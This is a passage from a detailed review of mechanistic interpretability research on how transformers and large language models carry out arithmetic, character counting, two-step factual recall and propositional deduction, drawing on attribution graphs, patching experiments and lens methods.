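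An overlapping team, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), then questioned whether the clock occurs at all in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined the networks Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the "pizza" and the "clock" network, the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed the same filled disc, as averaging would produce. They conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. If they are right, the "combine" step above misdescribes how these networks reach the angle of the sum, though the description of the final scoring by cosines still holds.

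*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network multiplies modulo 113 by adding exponents on circles. Modulo 5, for example, the nonzero numbers are all powers of 2: 1 = 2⁰, 2 = 2¹, 4 = 2² and 3 = 2³. Multiplying 3 by 4 means adding the exponents 3 and 2 modulo 4, which gives 1, so the answer is 2¹ = 2. A Fourier transform that takes the numbers in order of their exponents shows only a few clear waves in the network. The algorithm at first seemed much messier, with waves of every frequency, because researchers had used a different Fourier transform.

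### Addition in language models

Language models use similar waves for ordinary addition, which they learn from text. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies three models with 6 to 8 billion weights adding numbers from 0 to 99. The models represent each number on a generalized helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle of period 10 gives the last digit, and the circle of period 2 separates odd and even numbers.

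Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by running it on a prompt with a different first number and patching in a helix fitted to the original number. The fit has only nine components, but it raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial fit of the same size. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the last position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. They call this the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate how the MLPs combine the two helices.

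Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had studied two of the same models, along with Llama 3, and concluded that the models use no single algorithm for arithmetic. Their paper, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describes a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron responds to a pattern in the numbers and slightly raises the logits of matching answers. One neuron in Llama 3, for example, activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180. About 200 neurons per layer are enough for the model to do arithmetic, and the researchers classified 91 percent of these into types such as ranges, remainders and digit patterns. Ablating all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the prompts that fit it by 29 points on average, from about 95 percent, so the remaining types could often still produce the answer.

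In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) report that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, while the other works out its last digit. The second path uses features that act like entries in a lookup table, such as one that promotes answers ending in 5 when the inputs end in 6 and 9. If the rough estimate is anywhere from 88 to 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

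These accounts largely agree on what the models represent. The helix has a line for size and a circle for the last digit, the heuristics include ranges and remainders, and Claude has one path for size and another for the last digit. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 4 is a heuristic when studied alone, but it is also part of a wave of period 10. The accounts disagree about whether the parts form a single algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues, who studied all four arithmetic operations, consider waves only part of the mechanism, and the helix does explain addition better than multiplication or division.

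*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) connects the two levels of description. The researchers found 28 neurons in one MLP of Llama-3.1-8B that fall into clusters, and each cluster computes the sum for one period. The model uses the same neurons for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. When asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers patched the internal state from "6 + 8" into other questions about months, the model usually answered "February". The mechanism therefore meets the test of composition, because changing the intermediate sum changes the final answer to match. However, the two steps are an addition and a conversion, not inferences.

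*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that such a general circuit is a reason to trust the model on sums it has not seen, provided that the circuit controls the output. That condition matters because Llama often gets the sum right but the conversion wrong. Of the month questions it answered incorrectly, such as which month is twenty months after October, patching revealed the correct sum in 63 percent.

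Longer sums also require carrying, which either happens or doesn't in written arithmetic. According to research cited in *Close enough?* (2026), models represent the carry as a continuous signal, and noise can push it across the boundary between two digits, making the resulting digit off by one.

### Counting characters on a curve

Models also track quantities that the prompt doesn't state. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict where each line ends, although its input is tokens, not characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more characters with its space and full stop, and the model correctly starts a new line.

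Averaging the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150 gives 150 points along a twisting curve that fits in only about six dimensions. Replacing the position on this curve with that of a different count changed the model's decision about whether to break the line. A dictionary of learned features divides the curve into ten overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65.

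A curve has two advantages over a straight line. On a line, 150 counts would either be too close together to tell apart or require very large activations at one end. An attention head can also rotate a curve, but could only stretch or shift a line. Certain heads in Claude rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. Their attention to the previous line break then rises as the end of the line approaches, whatever the width. Later layers represent the number of characters left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

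This mechanism is less exact than modular addition. After the first layers, estimates of the count are typically off by about five characters. Inserting "@@", a marker used in records of code changes, draws some of the counting heads' attention away from the previous line break and can make the model miss the next line break.

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports that in a small transformer trained on the same kind of task, the curve forms abruptly, just as the model starts to predict line breaks accurately. Ablating the curve has no effect early in training but does more damage as the curve forms. T-Tech's *Chasing the counting manifold in open LLMs* found similar position features in open models, though automatic labels often did not reflect their role in counting.

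### Quantities and true-or-false predicates

When the count is 50 characters, Claude's features for 35 to 55 characters and for 45 to 65 are both active. Treating them as two true predicates would narrow the count only to between 45 and 55. The model gets a finer estimate from how strongly each feature is active, information that true-or-false values leave out.

Using a separate predicate for each count would restore the precision but hide how the model compares counts with widths. To express "ten or fewer characters left", a formula would have to pair every width with the counts just below it, which takes about 1,500 pairs for widths up to 150, whereas the model handles them all with one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing, but they call the extra complexity of the features a "complexity tax". The model comes closest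 to a true-or-false state at the end, when it computes whether the next word fits.

The input-output behaviour of modular addition has a simple logical description, consisting of 12,769 conditionals of the form "if the inputs are 3 and 4, the output is 7". The network Nanda and colleagues studied satisfied the conditionals for its training pairs both before and after grokking, first by memorizing the answers and later by adding cosines. Because those conditionals are true of the network at both stages, they cannot describe how it gets its answers.

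The mechanism does not resemble a derivation either. A proof that 3 + 4 = 7 could go through true statements such as "3 + 4 is one more than 3 + 3". The network has no such intermediate conclusions. It uses cosines, and each frequency contributes to the score of every candidate answer, including the wrong ones. The algorithm is still exact, because for a prime p the right answer gets the highest score for every pair of inputs. Researchers understand it well enough to predict which ablations will destroy the network's performance and which will improve it. Knowing how a small network works can also help to prove how accurate it is.

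## Two-step factual recall: Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Unlike a sum modulo 113, this answer has an obvious intermediate conclusion, that Dallas is in Texas. If each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, the inference joins two triples:

```
(Dallas, state, Texas) ∧ (Texas, capital, Austin)  →  (Dallas, state, capital, Austin)

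in general, for all h, b, t and all relations r₁, r₂:
(h, r₁, b) ∧ (b, r₂, t)  →  (h, r₁, r₂, t)
```

The shared term b, here Texas, is the bridge entity. The general form holds for any two relations, so a model that applied it would have something close to a rule of inference. But a model could answer correctly because it has memorized that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to find the model's internal representation of Texas and change it.

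### An attribution graph for one prompt

Lindsey and colleagues did this with attribution graphs, a method that a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), sets out in detail. An attribution graph shows which features affected which others on a single prompt. Building one takes five steps:

1. Train a transcoder to stand in for the model's MLPs. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
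2. Run the prompt, keeping the attention weights that the original model computed. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLPs', add the difference back as an "error node".
3. Calculate the effect of each feature on later features and on the answer. Because the attention weights stay fixed, the path between two features is linear, and the effect is the first feature's activation times a constant.
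4. Remove the features and connections that contribute little, and group similar features by hand.
5. Change the groups in the original model and see whether its behaviour changes as the graph predicts.

In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. Both groups then activate features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly, without going through the Texas features.

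Suppressing the Dallas features in Claude weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals led to answers that were not capitals. In the most direct test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Some swaps worked only when the new features were injected more strongly, and in those cases the new features represented something other than a US state.

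So Claude passes the test of composition on this prompt, but the derivation is only part of the reason it answers "Austin". The memorized shortcut supports the same answer, and the two contributions add up.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Nobody can interpret the error nodes. The graph also does not explain why a head attended to particular tokens, because the attention weights come from the original run. Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because the interventions hold activations in the earlier layers at their altered values, so the researchers give most weight to changes in the model's final answer.

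### Composition and comparison in a controlled test

Claude has probably read many texts that mention both Dallas and Austin. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They gave each of 2,000 entities 20 random relations to other entities, 40,000 facts in total, and trained an eight-layer transformer on all of them. For 95 percent of the facts, the training data also contained two-step combinations, about seven per fact. The remaining 5 percent appeared only on their own.

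The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but until then it never got more than 9.2 percent of new combinations right. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it got nearly all of them right if the facts had already appeared in other combinations, which is another case of grokking. When both facts had appeared only on their own, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

To find out why, the researchers used the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the output matrix as if it were the last layer. They also patched these middle states to see which ones the answer depended on. After grokking, the model worked in two stages:

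```
layers 0–5:   h, r₁  →  b      (looks up the first fact)
layers 5–8:   b, r₂  →  t      (looks up the second fact)
```

Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, so the upper layers cannot use a fact that only the lower layers store. Training on combinations puts a second copy in the upper layers, but only of facts that occur as a second step. For the facts that had appeared only on their own, the middle layers still held the right bridge entity and the right second relation, and then the second lookup failed. A formula for this network needs two predicates where the general rule has one:

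```
Low(h, r₁, b) ∧ High(b, r₂, t)  →  answer t
```

In a proof, every premise is available at every step. In this network, each step has its own stock of premises.

The need for storage may also explain the grokking. To memorize everything, the network has to store 40,000 facts and about 274,000 combinations. The two-stage circuit needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items, and weight decay favours the solution that stores less. As expected under this explanation, the model generalized sooner when the training data had more combinations per fact. With 18 combinations per fact, it answered 96.7 percent of new combinations correctly before it had finished fitting the training data.

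In a second task, the model compared two entities on an attribute such as age. It again needed long training, but this time it also succeeded with facts that had never appeared in a comparison. Neither lookup depends on the other's result, so the model does both in the lower layers, and the upper layers only compare the two values:

```
Low(e₁, age, v₁) ∧ Low(e₂, age, v₂) ∧ v₁ < v₂  →  younger
```

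The model needs only one copy of each fact here, and a fact it has seen only in isolation is already stored in the right place.

Wang and colleagues then made the task harder by withholding some entities' attribute values. The training data compared these entities only with entities whose values were given, so a proof comparing two of them has to go through other entities, using the transitivity of "younger". The model got 99.3 percent of these questions right, against 33.3 percent for guessing. It had inferred most of the missing values during training. For example, an entity that ranks above those with value 6 and below those with value 8 must have value 7. The model then used the same circuit as before to compare the inferred values. Its answers respect transitivity, but it does not reach them by chaining comparisons.

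### Repairing the second step

If separate storage causes the failure, running the same layers repeatedly should help, because the second lookup then uses the same weights as the first. Wang and colleagues found some improvement when layers shared weights. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained transformers that repeat one block of layers. These models first memorized the training data, then generalized to new combinations of familiar facts, and finally learned to combine facts that had never appeared in combinations during training. They could also handle longer chains than any in training if they ran the block more times. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also finds this weakness in the second step and proposes looping as a remedy.

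Grokking is weak evidence that a network has learned the two-stage circuit. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that, in transformers with shared weights, a model that has not yet grokked follows the same path on familiar facts as one that has. Some models that had grokked did not use the circuit.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, separated the two steps more carefully in a similar artificial world. After much more training, their model could combine facts when it had seen the first one only on its own, but never when it had seen the second one only on its own. They then removed from training every combination that used certain familiar facts as the second step. The model failed on exactly the questions that needed those facts as the second step, though it could still use them as the first.

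They also devised a patching test that distinguishes a bridge entity from an answer. In the Dallas example, one would take the intermediate activation from "the capital of the state containing Dallas" and patch it into "the largest city of the state containing Oakland". If the activation represents Texas, the model should answer "Houston", which is not the correct answer to either original prompt. In the trained model, these patches worked mainly in the middle layers, at the position of the first relation.

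The logit lens recovered the right bridge entity 92.1 percent of the time while the model was still only memorizing and could not answer new combinations, so being able to read the entity from a state did not mean that the model could use it. Success tracked whether the model represented an entity in the same direction regardless of how it had reached that entity. For example, Texas as the state containing Dallas should be represented like Texas as the state containing Houston. In the general formula, this consistency is automatic because b is the same term in both premises, but a network has to learn it. Consistency is also not enough by itself, since in larger models these representations lined up well before the model could answer new combinations.

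Ye and colleagues regard the success with unfamiliar first steps as an illusion. A transformer reads from left to right, so its state after "h, r₁" is the same whether the question ends there or continues with r₂. Training on single facts therefore shapes the state that the second step will use. Their judgment seems harsh, since a general mechanism should reuse a state for new purposes. But the success was fragile, appearing when 80 percent of the facts had occurred in combinations and disappearing when the share was 50 percent. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) adds a training task in which the model maps each bridge entity to itself, to create the link between the steps deliberately.

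In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), pretrained models such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts learned through fine-tuning, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. This fits the storage account if real facts appeared in many roles during pretraining. However, the division into lower and upper layers may be neater in small networks, as *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether the steps line up with successive layers in large language models.

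### How many steps current models can take

Measuring two-step recall is difficult because a model may have seen the subject and the answer together in training. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluded questions where this was likely. The best models still combined the two facts in about 80 percent of cases when the intermediate answer was a country, but in only 5 percent when it was a year.

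In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt tested newer models on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" and reported the results in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
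| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-step questions, every model scored at or near chance. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini were obtained with filler, a count from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers add no information about the question, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. Without filler, Gemini got 46 percent of two-step questions right. Greenblatt had no official way to switch off Gemini's written reasoning, and sees a small chance that some of it went undetected.

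*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, from September 2026, finds that GPT-6 Astra is much better at multi-hop questions than GPT-5.6 Sol, though still unreliable on some of them. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers a much wider range of tasks. It finds that, without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time on questions that take people about three minutes, and that this time horizon for frontier models has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

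Smaller models do much worse. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compares how well models find a person's birth year. All of them got at least 99 percent right when this took one step. When it took two steps, most models scored close to chance, and only transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50 percent.

Whether the facts are in the prompt or in the weights matters as much as how many the model must combine. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested large open models on chains of real facts, using only chains in which the model could answer each step separately. The three main models, from DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, answered 37 to 64 percent of two-step questions correctly from memory, and at most 12 percent of questions with four or more steps. When the prompt stated the facts, with invented names and 16 decoy chains, all three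 answered every two-step question correctly and at least 94 percent of three-step ones. Attention heads in any layer can read the prompt, but a fact in the weights is available only in the layers where training stored it, which would explain much of the difference.

However, putting the facts in the prompt does not guarantee that a model can combine them. Given a list of connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points, the same models could almost always name a neighbour of a given point, but could name a point exactly two connections away only 9 to 40 percent of the time. This task demands more than following one chain, because the model must follow several branches and rule out direct neighbours.

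### Reading the bridge with the Jacobian lens

The logit lens works poorly in earlier layers, because they represent words differently from the last layer. In July 2026, Anthropic published an improved version, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Leaving out a normalization step, it computes

```
J        =  average of  ∂(final residual stream at t′) / ∂(residual stream at t),   t′ ≥ t
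readout  =  W J x       (W is the output matrix, x the residual stream in a given layer)
```

The derivative measures how a small change in the residual stream would change the final layer, at the current position or any later one. Averaging over 1,000 prompts removes most of what is specific to a single prompt. The result is a list of words the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Replacing J with the identity matrix turns the formula into the logit lens.

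On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens has a separate direction for each word. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts, such swaps produced the answer that fit the swapped-in word 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

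Swapping the bridge took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the bridge before it has computed the answer. If the direction for "ant" already contained some "6", both swaps should take effect in the same layers. In a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 first, then 42, then 49 in successive layers of Opus 4.5.

The researchers also checked whether the lens finds the part of the activation that matters for the answer. For each bridge entity, they built a representation without the lens by averaging activations on prompts that imply the entity. They then split it into a part that 25 lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part held only 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61 percent of prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28 percent, and on only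 6 percent when the researchers kept the remainder from affecting the lens directions later on.

The word "workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that people become aware of information when the brain broadcasts it to many separate processes. Anthropic's researchers take no position on whether the models have experiences. They also claim less about function than the name suggests, because much of the processing bypasses these directions. When the model was asked to name an author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When it was asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap. The lens showed "Spanish" in both tasks, so it can show a concept that the current task does not use.

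Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, reviewed the work at Anthropic's request. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda finds the evidence for intermediate concepts convincing but notes that the lens identifies variables, not the algorithm that computes them. It also misses concepts that take more than one token, and Nanda expects it to produce false positives. A rival explanation is that the model gets from champagne to Paris without using France as an intermediate step, perhaps by combining a general "Frenchness" with a direction for capital cities in parallel. Nanda thinks the difference in timing between the two swaps counts against this. But when Nanda's team reproduced the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, they found that on some prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept.

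In October 2026, Anthropic described a refinement called the J++ lens. It sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate J for each, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the noisy clusters. It reveals intermediate concepts more reliably than the original lens, but it is still a single linear map for each layer, so Nanda's point about algorithms also applies to it.

### How general the second step is

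The general formula allows any relation to follow the bridge entity. The workspace researchers tested something similar by making the same swap, such as China for France, in prompts that asked for the country's capital, language or continent. All three answers changed to match. But across 16 such functions of countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap gave the right new answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. The lens may represent numbers badly, so some failures may come from the lens rather than the model.

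Still, Yang and colleagues, who did not use a lens, also found that countries were much better bridges than years. A rule of inference would work equally well whatever kind of thing b stood for. Current models often do compose the two facts, deriving Texas and using it to reach Austin. How far this extends to other facts depends on which combinations appeared in training and on whether the second fact is stored where the later layers can use it.

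## Propositional deduction in small and pretrained models

When a model recalls that Dallas is in Texas, the fact comes from its weights. In a deduction problem, the prompt supplies all the facts and rules, usually with letters or numbers in place of statements, so the model has to work from premises it has not seen before. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a common definition of the task. A fact is a proposition stated to be true, and a rule has the form

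```
A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ → B
```

A proposition is provable if it is a fact, or if it is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions are all provable. These rules contain no "not", and "or" never appears in a conclusion, so repeated modus ponens is enough to derive every proposition that follows from the facts and rules. A solver can work forward from the facts, adding conclusions as it goes, or backward from the question, looking for a rule that would prove the answer and then trying to prove that rule's conditions.

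### Searching backward through a tree

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a network to find paths in trees of 16 numbered nodes, where each node has at most two children. The prompt lists the edges, then names the goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf (a node without children). The model must write the path from the root to the goal. If we read an edge from 4 to 8 as the rule "if 4, then 8", the path is a proof of the goal from the root, and each rule in it has one condition.

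The network has 1.2 million weights and six layers, each with one attention head. After training on 150,000 trees, it found the path in 99.7 percent of new trees.

A node can have two children but only one parent, so the path is much easier to find from the goal upwards. As *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) points out, a solver has to trace the way from the goal to the root before it can give the path in the other direction. The network does this before it writes its first node. For the path 4, 8, 2, 5, 9, the last position of the prompt changes as follows:

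```
layer 1:   copies the goal, 9
layer 2:   finds the edge 5→9 and adds 5
layer 3:   finds the edge 2→5 and adds 2
layer 4:   finds the edge 8→2 and adds 8
layer 5:   finds the edge 4→8 and adds 4, the root
```

The first layer also copies each parent's number to the position of its child, much like a previous-token head. From the second layer on, each head attends to the edge that ends at the node it has just reached, and copies the parent. Brinkmann and colleagues call these deduction heads. A deduction head completes A B … B with A, the reverse of an induction head, which completes A B … A with B.

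This procedure is called backward chaining in symbolic AI. Moving from B to A is a sound search step because proving A is enough to prove B, although inferring A from B would be invalid. The search produces a proof only once it reaches something given, which here is the root.

The researchers tested this account with a method called causal scrubbing. If the head in layer 4 writes only the node three edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node there. They swapped the outputs of such heads between trees, and the model kept nearly all its performance on paths of up to five edges.

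This mechanism can follow at most five edges, because the first of the six layers only prepares the search. Paths can have up to 15 edges, so for longer ones the network also runs backward searches from other nodes, using positions that hold nothing useful, such as commas. The last layers then join these partial paths to the main one. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the activations at those positions after layer 4, predictions for paths of up to four edges did not change, while predictions for paths of more than five edges became much worse. Researchers do not fully understand how the network joins the partial paths.

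The other method is a guess that doesn't depend on where the goal is. For each edge that doesn't start at the current node, the heads in the last two layers raise the logit of the edge's parent and lower the logit of its child. They therefore never lower the logits of the current node's own children, and they raise the logits of those that have children themselves. As a result, the model favours a child that isn't a leaf, which is sensible when the goal is far away.

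The network therefore deduces up to a fixed depth and falls back on a heuristic beyond it. In principle, depth need not be so restrictive. If each layer could join two known paths end to end, the length covered would double with each layer, and four layers would be enough for 15 edges. Brinkmann and colleagues trained on shuffled edges but analysed only lists ordered from the leaves up to the root, so the evidence covers only that ordering.

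### Chaining rules in writing

A model that writes out its steps can use far fewer layers. Maltoni and Ferrara (2026), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, gave a small transformer five implications in random order, such as C>D, A>B, B>C, E>F and D>E, and asked whether A>F follows. The model had to write the chain from A as far as it goes, then 1 for yes or 0 for no. It had two layers with one attention head each, and no feed-forward layers. There are about 469 billion problems with the answer no, yet training on 3,072 examples was enough for near-perfect accuracy on new ones. About a fifth of the training runs succeeded within 250 passes through the data, and the researchers analysed models from those runs.

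Once the model has written "A>", the second-layer head finds a given rule that starts with A and copies its conclusion, B. After the next comma, the same head finds a rule whose condition is B and copies B again, which starts the next link. On average, the head gives more than 99 percent of its attention to the correct token in both steps. At the end, it checks whether F is among the conclusions in the chain it has written.

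These are induction heads in a new setting. In ordinary text their predictions are guesses, but here the same operation is a valid inference because A>B is stipulated to hold without exception. The mechanism is independent of content, since any letter can replace A, but it relies on conditions always occupying the same positions.

Writing out steps helps only if each step is easy to find from the one before. Maltoni and Ferrara trained a two-layer model of the same kind on the tree task, and it found only 54 percent of the paths from root to leaf. When they reversed the task so that the model wrote the path from leaf to root, it reached 99.7 percent after two passes through the data.

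### Shortcuts in place of deduction

Maltoni and Ferrara also trained models to give only the final yes or no. A six-layer model has enough depth to follow five rules internally, but after training on 150,000 examples it had memorized them and did no better than chance on new ones.

One earlier model had seemed to succeed without writing any steps, but it had learned to count letters. In that version of the data, every problem with the answer "no" contained one more distinct letter than the problems with the answer "yes". The tree data from Brinkmann and colleagues had a similar flaw, in that away from the main path, a child always had a higher number than its parent. Models asked only whether a leaf was reachable from the root got 80 to 90 percent right with this flaw in the data and 50 to 60 percent without it. The backward-chaining circuit did not depend on the flaw, because Maltoni and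 Ferrara found the same mechanism when they trained a model to write full paths on the corrected data.

The full paths seem to help because, unlike a single yes or no, they include easier problems that the model can learn first. The last nodes of a path are close to the goal, so predicting them takes little search, and early in training the model was much more accurate on these than on the first nodes. It could then extend what it had learned to longer searches.

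Careful data generation can remove a particular flaw, but some shortcuts come from logic itself. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied BERT, an earlier language model from Google, on problems with rules of the form defined above. They showed that some choice of weights lets BERT solve these problems by deduction, but training produced different weights. The trained model scored well on new problems generated in the same way as its training data but failed on problems generated differently, although the logic was the same.

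Adding a rule to a problem can make more propositions provable but never fewer, so the answer is more likely to be "true" when a problem has many rules. A model can use the number of rules to predict the answer without applying any of them. Zhang and colleagues argue that such statistical features can be countless and very complicated, which makes them hard to remove from the data. High accuracy on unseen problems is therefore weak evidence of deduction unless the test problems come from a different distribution than the training problems or researchers have traced how the model computes its answers.

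### The circuit for "A or B implies C"

Pretrained language models learn from general text that researchers cannot control, but researchers can test them on problems with interchangeable letters. *A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) uses problems with two rules, such as "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and three facts, such as "A is true", "B is false" and "D is true". The task is to find the truth value of C. After a few worked examples, the models answer with a short proof: "A is true; A or B implies C; so C is true."

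The problem is easy for a person, but the models' accuracy was only moderate. On problems with "or", Mistral-7B got about 70 percent of the proofs right and Gemma-2-9B about 83 percent. On a version that also included "and", Gemma-2-27B got 86 percent, according to the main text. An appendix, however, describes its accuracy as nearly perfect.

Hong and colleagues concentrated on the first letter of the proof. To write "A", the model must already have identified the rule about C and which of its conditions is true. On the "or" problems, every wrong proof started with a wrong first letter. If the question is about E instead, the proof should start with "D". They therefore measured the logit difference between "A" and "D", and patched activations between prompts that differed only in whether the question was about C or E.

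In Gemma-2-9B, they found 13 important heads and sorted them into four families:

| Family | Heads | Where they attend | Score without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 4 | from the C in the question to the rule that concludes C | −0.97 |
| Rule-moving | 3 | from the end of the prompt to the C in the question | −0.40 |
| Fact-processing | 4 | from the end of the prompt to the relevant fact | 0.17 |
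| Decision | 2 | from the end of the prompt to the letter that should come next | −1.11 |

The scores come from a test of whether the circuit is sufficient, in which the researchers ran the prompt about C but held every head outside the circuit at its activations from the prompt about E. A score of 1 means that the model favours "A" over "D" as strongly as it normally does, and −1 means that it favours "D" just as strongly. The score was 0.94 with all 13 heads in the circuit free to vary and −1 with none free. Removing any one family from the circuit lowered the score to 0.17 or less, so each family is essential. Mistral-7B has a similar circuit, which scored 0.98.

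Further experiments supported the roles of the heads. Swapping the order of the two rules left the correct answer unchanged, but when the researchers patched in the rule-locating heads' keys from the swapped prompt, those heads found the wrong rule and the logit difference fell. The researchers also exchanged the truth values of A and B, so that the proof should start with "B". In Mistral, patching the keys at the facts then had a clear effect only for a group containing two of the fact-processing heads. The decision heads responded to changes in their queries but not in their keys, so they receive information about which letter to pick from earlier heads rather than reading the truth values themselves.

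Almost all of this happens after the models reach the question. Hong and colleagues call the strategy lazy because the models do not work out in advance what follows from the rules and facts. Mistral and Gemma-2-9B reuse their rule-locating and decision heads later in the proof, when they write down the rule they used.

In Gemma-2-9B, patching any feed-forward layer except the first mostly changed the score by less than 0.1, so these layers seemed to matter little. But they could still do logical work that is the same for both questions. Patching would miss such work, and the sufficiency test couldn't rule it out because it left the feed-forward layers active.

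The 0.94 is also stronger evidence that the circuit finds the right rule than that it judges the rule's conditions. A circuit can favour "A" over "D" once it has identified the rule in question, even if it cannot tell A from B. In both Gemma-2-9B and Mistral, removing the fact-processing heads did less damage than removing any other family of heads. Mistral also answered 96 percent of the questions about the one-condition rule correctly but only 70 percent of those about the "or" rule, so its main difficulty was probably choosing between the "or" rule's two conditions.

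### Telling "and" from "or"

If every problem uses "or", a model can start its proof with whichever condition is true, and need not represent the word "or" at all. Mixing the two connectives removes this option. When A is true and B is false, they require different proofs:

| Rule | First letter of the proof | Value of C |
|---|---|---|
| A or B implies C | A | true |
| A and B implies C | B | undetermined |

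In the second row, C is undetermined rather than false, because a rule whose conditions fail does not settle its conclusion.

Only Gemma-2-27B had to solve both kinds of problem. When Hong and colleagues changed "or" to "and" and nothing else, they found two heads in the same layer that attend to the connective in the relevant rule and strongly affect the decision heads. These two heads are the clearest sign in a pretrained model of a component that uses a logical connective. They also attend to facts, so they may combine the facts with the connective, but the researchers did not establish what the heads compute.

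Hong and colleagues report no such heads with a strong effect in the 9-billion-weight model. However, they studied this model only on "or" problems, where the connective never changes, so the result isn't a fair comparison between sizes. The 27-billion-weight model also works more in parallel, with some fact-processing heads affecting the answer directly instead of through the decision heads. They had less computing power for this larger model and examined it less thoroughly.

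Hong and colleagues found more detailed evidence about connectives in small transformers trained only on these problems. Three layers with three attention heads each, and no feed-forward layers, were enough for perfect accuracy on a version with longer chains. Each question concerned either the chain with a connective or the chain without one, and a single direction in the second layer's output distinguishes the two cases. When the researchers subtracted this direction on questions about the chain without a connective, the model began its proof as if asked about the other chain.

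For questions about the chain with a connective, the first two layers already select candidates. A linear classifier trained on the second layer's output always picked a true variable when the connective was "or" and a false one when it was "and". The third layer identifies which two variables lead to the queried conclusion. Only a candidate that is also one of these two can start the proof:

```
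or:    true variables   ∩  variables that lead to the conclusion
and:   false variables  ∩  variables that lead to the conclusion
```

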